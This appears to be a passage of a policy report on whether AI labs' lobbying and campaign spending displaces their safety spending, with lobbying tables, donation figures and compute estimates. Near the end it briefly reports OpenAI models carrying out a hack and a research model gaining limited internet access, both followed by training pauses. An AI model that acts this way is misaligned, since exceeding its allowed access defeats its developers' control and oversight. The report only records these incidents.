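The strongest test of whether political risk causes lobbying uses three budget crises during the Obama presidency, including the disputes over the debt ceiling and the government shutdown. These crises arose because politicians failed to agree, so an outside economic shock is less likely to explain a rise in lobbying. Each crisis also had its own name, so the researchers could identify the firms that talked about it most. Among the affected firms, a one standard deviation rise in political risk raised the probability of lobbying on the budget by 2.4 percentage points. Firms that depended on government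 revenue talked about the crises more, and they might have lobbied more during a budget fight anyway. Still, this is reasonable evidence that political risk can cause lobbying.

The details suggest that political spending did not displace hiring and investment, although the table shows lobbying going up as both went down. Large firms were mainly responsible for the increase in donations, while small firms cut hiring and investment the most. If political spending had taken money from investment, the firms that spent more on politics should have made the largest cuts. Real options theory predicts that risk will make firms put off hiring and investment whether or not they lobby.

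Like the newspaper index, the measure mixes negotiable risks with ones that lobbying cannot change. The effect of negotiable decisions alone might be larger than the average in the table, but nobody can tell from these data. The 18.6 percent increase in lobbying is also relative to spending that is usually small. For a lab that spent $5 million a year on lobbying, it would be less than $1 million.

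### Connections, innovation and talent

Research on innovation is closer to the claim's last step, because safety research is more like developing a new product than building a factory. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) linked Italian records of firms, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014 with company accounts, patents and election results. In their model, political connections help a firm by easing its bureaucratic and regulatory burden.

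They found that market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to have political connections and much less likely to innovate, a pattern they call a leadership paradox. Connected firms were more likely to survive, and their revenue and employment grew faster, but their productivity did not. Industries with more connected firms were less dynamic.

The evidence for a causal effect is stronger for growth than for innovation. Akcigit and colleagues confirmed the growth results with a regression discontinuity design based on close elections. When a few votes decide who wins, firms connected to the winners should resemble firms connected to the losers in most other ways, so a later difference in growth probably comes from the connection. They report this check for growth and productivity but not for innovation.

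The fall in innovation among market leaders has several possible explanations. Political connections might let a leading firm hold its position without new ideas, or managers might pursue politicians instead of inventions. Market leadership could also produce both the connections and the fall in innovation, since a firm that has already won its market has less to gain from innovating and more to protect. Only the diversion of managers' effort is crowding out in this report's sense. A frontier developer also differs from a settled market leader, because a lab that stopped improving its models would soon lose its place to a rival.

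Rent-seeking may also affect which careers people choose. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1991 that the most talented people go where their ability earns the most. In their account, the whole economy benefits when these people start companies and invent things, but it loses their ideas as well as their time when they can earn more by winning transfers from others. They found that countries with more engineering students tended to grow faster, while those with more law students tended to grow more slowly.

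In a simple model of this choice in Corchón's survey, with *r* at 1, people enter a contest until their number reaches √(*V*/ρ), where ρ is what each could earn from productive work. A $10 billion prize attracts five competitors if each could earn $400 million elsewhere, and ten if each could earn only $100 million. Higher returns to productive work should therefore limit rent-seeking in AI, where skilled researchers are so valuable.

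Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny support their theory of displacement with a correlation between countries. But countries with many law students may also differ in their history, legal systems or wealth, and lawyers do some work that helps an economy grow, such as enforcing contracts. The theory is also about people choosing a career, not a company dividing its budget. Most lobbyists could not do alignment research, so a lab that hires one takes nobody away from it. Safety research is more likely to lose the time of the few people who understand both the models and the politics, because officials want to hear from the same experts that safety teams need.

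## What AI labs spend on political influence

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.2 million. Both sums were company records, but they are far less than the $1.6 billion that each of five labs would spend competing for a $10 billion prize in the contest model. However, lobbying reports leave out much political spending, including campaign donations, which are much larger.

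### What the law makes companies disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ their own lobbyists to file quarterly reports. A company must estimate its lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000 and list the topics and bills its lobbyists discussed, the lobbyists' names, and the parts of government they contacted. It doesn't have to reveal which side it took. In early 2026, Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill about export controls. Their reports don't show that Anthropic has argued for tight controls on chips and Nvidia against them.

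Companies also don't have to report how much they spend lobbying on each topic. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That total includes the whole fee from any client whose report mentions AI, even if most of the work concerned something else.

Talks about releasing a model can easily fall outside the Act. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who attends a few meetings in Washington doesn't qualify, so the company's lobbying report need not name them. The company should still include the executive's pay for those hours in its total.

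The Act also covers contact with only certain officials, mainly members of Congress and their staff, people at the White House, and senior agency appointees. A lab's engineers could spend weeks with the career officials who test models, and none of it would count as lobbying. Written answers to a senior official's request for specific information don't count either.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much lobbying reports can leave out. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that the company fought the Pentagon in early 2026 over how the military could use its models. Anthropic (2026) reported that its lobbyists discussed military procurement and its "acceptable use policy" with Congress and the White House that quarter. It did not list the Pentagon among the bodies they contacted, so any direct talks between the two sides are missing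 from the report.

Federal lobbying reports are not meant to cover lobbying of state or foreign governments. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were supporting opposing bills in Illinois, according to *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI also has an entry, dating from April 2024, in Germany's lobby register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, OpenAI, 2025). In California, it filed a *Statement of Members* (OpenAI, 2026), a form for limited liability companies that run or sponsor campaign committees.

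Spending on public relations and strategic advice also mostly goes undisclosed. According to Bloomberg Government, the defence company TurbineOne pays a lobbying firm for advice on how to talk about AI, but neither has to disclose the fees because the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne. ProPublica notes that organisations that spend very little on lobbying don't have to report it, while others wrongly include state lobbying or legal work in their totals.

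Two accurate reports may measure different things, because the law lets companies choose between accounting methods. Anthropic uses the Act's definition of lobbying. Nvidia (2026) used a definition from the tax code, which includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public but counts contacts with fewer federal officials. A small difference between the two companies' totals is therefore weak evidence that one lobbied more than the other.

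### Lobbying quarter by quarter

The table shows the spending Anthropic and OpenAI reported, in thousands of dollars. Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from Legilist and OpenAI's up to the end of 2025 come from Ithildin, which both compile the companies' filings. Figures for the most recent quarter come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

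| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | No report of its own | 260 |
| Q1 2024 | 100 | 340 |
| Q2 2024 | 150 | 480 |
| Q3 2024 | 220 | 430 |
| Q4 2024 | 250 | 510 |
| Q1 2025 | 360 | 560 |
| Q2 2025 | 920 | 620 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,010 | 920 |
| Q4 2025 | 840 | 890 |
| Q1 2026 | 1,560 | 1,020 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,970 | 1,200 |

Anthropic's quarterly spending grew almost twentyfold in a little over two years, and OpenAI's grew 3.5-fold. Anthropic also spent $210,000 in 2023, before it filed its own reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

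Anthropic's two largest increases in lobbying spending coincided with different political disputes. Its spending rose by $560,000 in the second quarter of 2025, when Congress was considering a provision to bar state AI laws. OpenAI and Google supported the provision, Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate removed it that July. That dispute was over a general law, so a lab would have had reason to lobby even if officials never made case-by-case decisions. The increase of $720,000 in early 2026 coincided with the Pentagon dispute, which concerned Anthropic alone. But three of the seven lobbyists in that quarter's report were new, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic might have hired them without the dispute.

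The larger companies still spend far more. This table is in millions of dollars.

| Company | All of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet | 13.1 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The 2025 totals for the four larger companies come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Microsoft's first-quarter figure is calculated from the 13 percent second-quarter rise reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Issue One gives a somewhat higher second-quarter figure for Microsoft, about $3 million. Alphabet's figures cover all its subsidiaries, and Google alone spent $3.57 million in the second quarter.

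Meta's total is a poor measure of its interest in AI rules, because its lobbyists also work on children's online safety, privacy and data flows. Its spending has also been fairly steady, at $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Nvidia's lobbying grew roughly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, the year of its deal with the government over H20 chip sales to China.

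### Why the third-quarter total looks too high

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the government watchdog POGO, puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, up 23 percent from the second quarter. That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.42 million, about $1.7 million less.

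POGO may have counted outside firms' fees twice. A company with its own lobbyists must include what it pays outside firms in its total, and each firm also reports that income in a separate filing, so adding the two counts the same money twice. Aquia Group, for example, reported $240,000 from Anthropic over four filings, according to Congress.wiki.

Other published totals also seem to involve double counting. Ithildin adds $1.94 million in fees from three firms to the $5.01 million in OpenAI's own reports, raising the total by 39 percent. The Washington Examiner gives Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 as $1.1 million, though the company reported $840,000. The gap in POGO's figures is 38 percent of the companies' own total, close to the percentage Ithildin added for OpenAI. The similarity could be a coincidence, but double counting would explain POGO's entire gap.

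POGO's growth rate could still be about right if outside fees rose at roughly the same pace as the rest of the spending. In that case, the three companies' own reports for the third quarter would total about $5.4 million. That would still be a combined record, in the first full quarter after the government restricted Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### What the lobbyists discussed

Most entries in Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter concern general law, not decisions that officials can bargain over. Its longest list has 25 entries, and 15 of them are bills or budgets before Congress. These include the KIDS Act on children's online safety, two bills on military AI, and one that would create a commission on the future of the economy. Of the other ten, one is a rule on chip exports and nine are broad topics such as health care, energy and "Artificial Intelligence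 Oversight".

Only the entry on military procurement, supply-chain risk and Anthropic's acceptable use policy plainly concerns decisions about Anthropic itself. "Export Controls and Distillation" could refer to decisions about Anthropic or about all labs. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which lets a rival copy some of the other model's abilities. Anthropic's lobbyists had reason to discuss both chip sales to China, which affect every lab, and the controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic's models in June.

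The number of entries doesn't measure effort, since a lobbyist might mention a dozen bills in one meeting and spend a month on one export decision. The list of government bodies contacted gives a better hint. In the first quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists contacted Congress and the White House. In the second, they also contacted the Commerce and Treasury departments, whose secretaries both became involved in the dispute over its models. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a "scramble to negotiate" after the export controls. But the controls came with less than three weeks of the quarter left, so they probably account for a small part of the $1.97 million.

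A general bill can also settle one company's dispute. Anthropic's first-quarter report lists the annual defence bill, including provisions on the Pentagon's acceptable use policy for AI. Congress could add a clause to that bill that applied to every supplier, even if everyone involved knew that one supplier's dispute had prompted it.

OpenAI's reports are much less informative. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 names no bills and lists its topics as AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. The description for the second quarter of 2026 was much the same. During that quarter, OpenAI worked with the White House on the June executive order about vetting models, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. The government also requested restrictions on GPT-5.6 that quarter. It is unclear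 whether "cybersecurity" covers either of these matters.

Nvidia's lobbying report for early 2026 lists general rules, including changes to the export regulations and three bills on chips and remote access to them. The company's lobbyists also contacted the Commerce Department, which decides individual licences, but the report does not mention any licence.

The filings don't show exactly how much Anthropic spent on negotiable decisions, but they set a rough upper limit of $3.53 million, the total it reported for the first half of 2026. The true amount is probably well below that, unless the company spent heavily on things the Act doesn't cover.

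### Campaign money

Campaign groups receive much larger sums. Companies cannot legally give directly to federal candidates, but they and their owners can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which campaign independently of the candidates they support. By April 2026, the technology industry's leading figures had put more than $190 million into such groups, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

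Much of this money never belonged to a lab. The table separates the main donors.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $20 million |
| Meta | Company | Its own groups, mostly for state elections | Tens of millions |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million; he withdrew a planned second $25 million |
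| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | MAGA Inc. | $25 million |
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway | Investors | Leading the Future | Over $100 million announced, including Brockman's share |
| Safety groups, lab employees and other donors | Mostly private | Candidates who favour regulation | $48 million |

Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports replacing state AI laws with one national framework and campaigns against legislators who favour tougher rules. It has done less than its opponents feared. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the PAC had spent $28.4 million and had more than $20 million left, counting its affiliates. Together, these sums are about half the amount announced at its launch. Part of the difference may be money that donors promised but never paid, such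 as Brockman's second $25 million, and part may be running costs.

Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew that donation partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Conway also came to regret giving to the group, according to his adviser, and Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. A lab that depends on researchers who want regulation may therefore harm itself by fighting regulation, even when an executive does so with private money.

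In 2025 Meta used its own money to set up groups including the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports candidates for state office. This money comes from the same corporate accounts that fund Meta's AI research, so the spending could in principle displace safety work, though Meta can afford both.

Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action also came from the company. It is more than two and a half times the roughly $7.4 million in lobbying expenses Anthropic reported from the start of 2024 to June 2026. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic restricted the gift to policy education. The gift can still support campaigns indirectly, because the group can use it to pay for education and spend other donors' money on campaigns. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the California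 legislator who wrote SB 53.

Groups and donors that favour regulation had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October, according to Curi. Some of the money came from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood, a safety research organisation. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has long financed AI safety groups, and a fund connected to it also hires lobbyists, according to Legis1.

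By October, the safety side had spent more than Leading the Future, though probably not more than the whole industry, since Leading the Future's total leaves out Meta's groups and other super PACs. The safety side's spending still complicates the common view that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI security, told POGO.

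If Brockman gives $25 million of his own money, OpenAI's safety budget does not change. But officials may not distinguish between a company and its president, so a private donation can win goodwill that helps the company. Donations from founders and investors could therefore increase OpenAI's political influence faster than one would expect from its accounts. Its safety teams would lose only the time that executives give to politics.

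A donation to MAGA Inc. is closer to what the claim predicts than one to Leading the Future, which wants to change general law. MAGA Inc. supports President Trump, whose officials decide when labs may release particular models. Bloomberg Government reports that technology executives have also given millions towards rebuilding the East Wing of the White House. A donor might make such gifts out of conviction, and there is no public evidence that the Brockmans' donation affected any decision about OpenAI.

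### Should lobbying for safety rules count?

Some of the labs' lobbying aims to make AI companies more careful. Whether it should be grouped with lobbying for an export licence depends on which step of the crowding-out claim is in question.

The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would reduce developers' legal reasons to invest in safety, while the one Anthropic preferred would add some. According to Munis, the first would protect frontier developers from liability if their models caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The second would make developers publish safety and child protection plans, and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could cause a catastrophe. Each bill would apply to a whole class of developers, so neither is a favour to one company in the ordinary sense.

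David Sacks, while he was the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging startups. A safety rule can help the company that asks for it. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework, so a law requiring one would cost it less than it would cost a rival without one. The economist Bruce Yandle described this mixture of public-spirited and commercial motives in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed their legal competitors for a day.

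Anthropic's possible gain gives legislators a reason to look closely at the details of the Illinois proposal. It doesn't settle whether the state needs safety plans, just as the bootleggers' profit didn't settle whether the law they benefited from was a good one. A rule that requires the same paperwork from small and large companies protects the large ones, whereas a rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power mostly burdens labs that can afford to comply. Anthropic's support for a rule with a high threshold would be harder to explain as an attack on startups.

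Political spending here includes all the money and staff time a lab uses to influence policy, whatever the purpose, because the purpose doesn't change what the lab gives up. A lobbyist costs the same whether they are asking for a safety law or for an exemption from one, and an alignment researcher who spends a week briefing senators loses a week of research either way.

The purpose of the spending matters a great deal for deciding what caused it. A lab would have reason to lobby for or against a safety law even if officials had no discretion. It might even spend more then, because a statute lasts longer than an official's favour and is harder to change. The growth in Anthropic's lobbying during the 2025 fight over state AI laws is therefore not evidence that discretion leads labs to spend on politics, though spending on the Pentagon dispute could be.

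Successful lobbying for a safety law could also raise total safety spending. Suppose a lab takes $3 million from its safety budget to campaign for mandatory testing, and the resulting law makes five labs each spend $10 million more a year on tests. The industry then spends $50 million more a year on safety. If the campaign fails, the lab has cut $3 million of safety work and no new spending replaces it.

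## What AI labs spend on safety

No AI lab publishes an audited safety budget, and companies file no reports on safety work like the ones they must file on lobbying. Outsiders have to estimate safety spending from what labs reveal about their computing power, accounts, staff and research.

### One week of computing power

The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety research used about 6 percent of the computing power in its AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. The company published the estimate that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

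According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's figure for safety research excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing power for the classifiers that screen for misuse. Both exclusions lower the figure, which Anthropic describes as conservative.

Press accounts differ on what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the research that AI carries out, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as AI-driven work's share of all research computing power. Only the 6 percent estimate, for safety's share of research computing power, is clear enough to use.

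A lab's safety share depends heavily on what it counts as safety and what total it divides by. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs publish audited breakdowns of how they use their computing power. In their invented example, a lab uses 64 percent for research that improves capabilities, 4 percent for other research, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and most of the rest to serve customers. The table treats all the "other research" as safety research.

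| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All computing power | 4% |
| Other research | All research | 6% |
| Other research and classifiers | All computing power | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | All research and classifiers | 11% |

The second row is closest to Anthropic's method. A critic could quote 4 percent and a press office 11 percent for the same lab.

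Work that serves both safety and capabilities is harder to classify. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They want a definition that governments or labs could use to slow AI progress, so they would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. Such a rule suits their purpose but will understate safety spending. If work with both purposes took 10 percent of Anthropic's research computing power, on top of the 6 percent used for safety alone, safety's share could be anywhere from 6 to 16 percent, depending on how that work was classified.

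A single week may also be unusual. Suppose a safety team uses 6 of the 100 units of computing power that a lab uses each week. If a large training run ends and the lab's total falls to 60, safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent even though the team still uses 6 units.

Anthropic's main caveat is that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so its share of computing power is a poor guide to overall effort. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* offers some support. It scored 477 contributions to safety research and judged that only 2.7 percent needed a frontier model, or special access to one, for their main result. Among the most cited quarter of papers, the figure was 7.3 percent. About 64 percent of all contributions used weaker models or none, and the rest benefited from stronger models but did not depend on them.

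Researchers who can't get access to frontier models have to choose questions they can answer without them. Published research may therefore understate how much computing power safety teams would use if they had it. If a company gives a low share of its computing power to safety, the safety team could have all it needs, or the company could have turned down its requests.

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the estimate. The company calls its measures a prototype and plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations monitor them. But it says computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

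Dean and Larsen are more cautious. A lab could move some research to computers outside the audit or label capability research as something else, and staff might mislabel it without meaning to deceive anyone. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a lab's total computing power, the error could be larger than the share the lab uses for safety research.

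### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

No comparable figure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appears to be public. But in July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment, which would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the share of computing power it had promised and had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

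OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure was a share of the fixed stock of computing power it had in 2023. *Leading AI companies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power grows about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, 20 percent of the 2023 stock would be less than 1 percent of its total three years later. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full and still be giving safety a smaller share than Anthropic does.

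### What the accounts can show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), for its planned share offering, falls under American accounting rules that require a company to report its total research and development expense. The rules don't require a breakdown by purpose, so an alignment researcher's salary can go into the same line as the cost of training a commercial model, and investors have no right to see the two separately.

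The document sets out a legal duty that might influence Anthropic's safety budget. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally have the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. But this duty doesn't set a minimum for safety spending, and directors could satisfy it with many different budgets.

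Other labs' accounts are even less useful. Alphabet and Meta report research spending for the whole company, which includes work on phones and headsets.

A rough calculation suggests the scale of this spending at Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which includes the week that Anthropic measured. If half of that went to research and development, 6 percent of that half would be about $300 million. If only a tenth did, the 6 percent share would be about $60 million, still about 30 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the previous quarter. The share that went to research and development is unknown, and neither figure includes salaries.

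Labs also pay for safety research outside the company. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, lists these programmes. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. A Google DeepMind fund gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic funds research fellows and mentors them for four months. The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grant programme at Meta or xAI.

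The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, said in March 2026 that it would invest a much larger sum, at least $1 billion within a year. One of its main areas is "AI resilience", which covers independent testing, industry standards and safety research. The total also includes health, and the foundation did not say how it would divide the money. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved from the company to lead the resilience work. The foundation's grants should not be counted as OpenAI's safety spending, because they do not come from the company's own budget.

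### Counting people

The Future of Life Institute asked labs how many full-time technical staff worked on teams focused mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported ten or more staff working on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to trick its models.

You can tell little about a team's size from its name, and a list of teams can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's answer included its preparedness team, which the company disbanded that July, according to a disputed Financial Times report. When a company closes a team, its members may continue the same work elsewhere in the company, so the closure does not necessarily mean a cut in safety spending.

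Researchers can also count safety staff from profiles on professional networks such as LinkedIn. But OpenAI and Anthropic give many technical employees the title "member of technical staff" whatever they work on. The count therefore depends on what people write about themselves, and it leaves out alignment researchers who don't mention their field.

Job postings contain more detail. The usual method is to save a lab's careers page at regular intervals, sort the postings by title and description, and compare each category's share over time. The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used an AI coding agent to read the postings of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Using an agent is quick, but someone still has to decide whether engineers who protect model weights or build evaluation software belong under safety.

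*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined open roles in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of postings for sales and related work had grown from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent of postings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The paper gives no separate figure for safety, so safety researchers are presumably included in the research category, along with people who make models more capable.

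These percentages measure job postings, not the existing workforce. A posting may lead to ten hires or none, and a team with many vacancies may be large or may not exist yet. A lab that can fill research jobs through personal contacts also has less need to advertise them than to advertise hundreds of sales jobs. So the low share for research doesn't show that the labs were neglecting it.

An unsigned analysis of postings from May 2026, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), counts 195 sales roles at OpenAI, or 29 percent of the total, which is close to the March figure. It also counts 58 roles in "trust and safety", or about 9 percent. Trust and safety teams mostly deal with abuse of a product, such as fraud or harassment. If these roles count as safety jobs, OpenAI was advertising more safety jobs in May than research jobs of all kinds in March, based on Denain and Hutcheson's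 research share. Otherwise, it may have been advertising very few safety jobs.

There is little evidence on whether safety hiring is rising or falling. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board, noticed that OpenAI had posted fewer safety-relevant jobs over the previous year and Google DeepMind had posted more (*Understanding trends in our AI job postings*). It also warned that employers often don't advertise roles for very experienced people. By July 2026 labs were trying to strengthen their safety teams, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

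Policy jobs are also hard to count. Denain and Hutcheson found ten government sales roles at each of OpenAI and Anthropic, but selling software to an agency is different from lobbying it, even when both involve the same officials. Anthropic's report for early 2026 lists seven lobbyists, which is a minimum count of its policy jobs because the report leaves out most policy analysts and communications staff.

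No published series appears to track how many safety, capability and policy staff the labs employ over time. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which could be used to build a series for vacancies at those two labs. It would show whether policy vacancies grew faster than safety vacancies after June 2026, but not whether a change in one caused a change in the other.

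Staff numbers are also becoming a worse measure of research effort. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Monitoring has also become more automated. Anthropic's automated systems flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and people review only about 50 of them. A lab could therefore greatly expand its safety work without hiring anyone.

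### Publications and ratings

The Future of Life Institute also counts each company's published research on extreme risks from AI. The count includes work on models' dangerous abilities, their internal workings and how to supervise them. It excludes papers on factual errors, as well as the technical documents released with new models. The table shows this count beside the institute's overall grades, which run from A+ to F.

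| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | C | C |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | D | D+ |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D | F |

The five labs published 39 such papers in each of 2024 and 2025. At their early 2026 pace, they would publish about 55 that year. But the yearly figures may not be fully comparable, because the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman collected the papers up to July 2025 and the institute's staff added the later ones.

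A paper count gives a short note the same weight as a two-year project. It misses work that a lab keeps secret, which may include the most useful security research. The count can also fall when a lab publishes in other ways. OpenAI, for example, started an alignment blog in December 2025 to share unfinished work sooner. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead measures safety's share of labs' publications, but its author doubts that we can learn much from this share about what matters.

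Seven experts graded the labs after reviewing evidence on 37 indicators, including testing, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. They gave no lab better than a D+ for its plans to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, before the Accord and the export controls on Anthropic's models.

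A lower grade doesn't necessarily mean lower spending. OpenAI's grade fell in an edition that added indicators for military use and for how companies respond to serious incidents, neither of which measures a research budget. The experts also marked down labs that had weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the weaker promises as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. But a lab can weaken a promise, as Anthropic did in February, without cutting its safety budget.

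The index is flawed as evidence about crowding out because it grades companies partly on how they engage with safety regulation. A lab that lobbies against a safety bill can lose marks for the lobbying itself. If labs with more political spending had lower grades, the correlation would partly reflect lobbying being counted in both measures.

### Pauses and delays

Safety budgets may leave out some of the largest safety costs of 2026, such as pauses in training. According to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, Sam Altman called a hack by OpenAI's own models "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluation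 of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

In his November essay, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, to begin training its next model, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said the delay did not follow an incident. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

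The cost of a pause depends on what the lab does with its chips in the meantime. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing power, or about $110 million a day. Suppose a lab with the same bill paused work on a third of its chips for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's second pause. If the chips stood idle, the lab would waste about $400 million, more than a whole quarter of Anthropic's safety research, estimated at $300 million. If it used them to serve customers or run other experiments, it would lose much less, but it would still reach the market later, which could be the larger loss in a close race.

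Pauses are a form of safety spending, but they can hold up safety work, and even a long one may achieve little. OpenAI's second pause stopped evaluations along with everything else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate excludes what Anthropic's staff might achieve in those weeks, which was the stated reason for the delay.

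Permanent safeguards can cost more than a pause. OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20 percent to its computing costs, more than three times Anthropic's 6 percent for safety research, although the two figures are percentages of different totals. A lab could be spending heavily on safety even if its researchers complained of too few chips, provided most of the money went to monitoring models it had already built.

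### The direction since 2024

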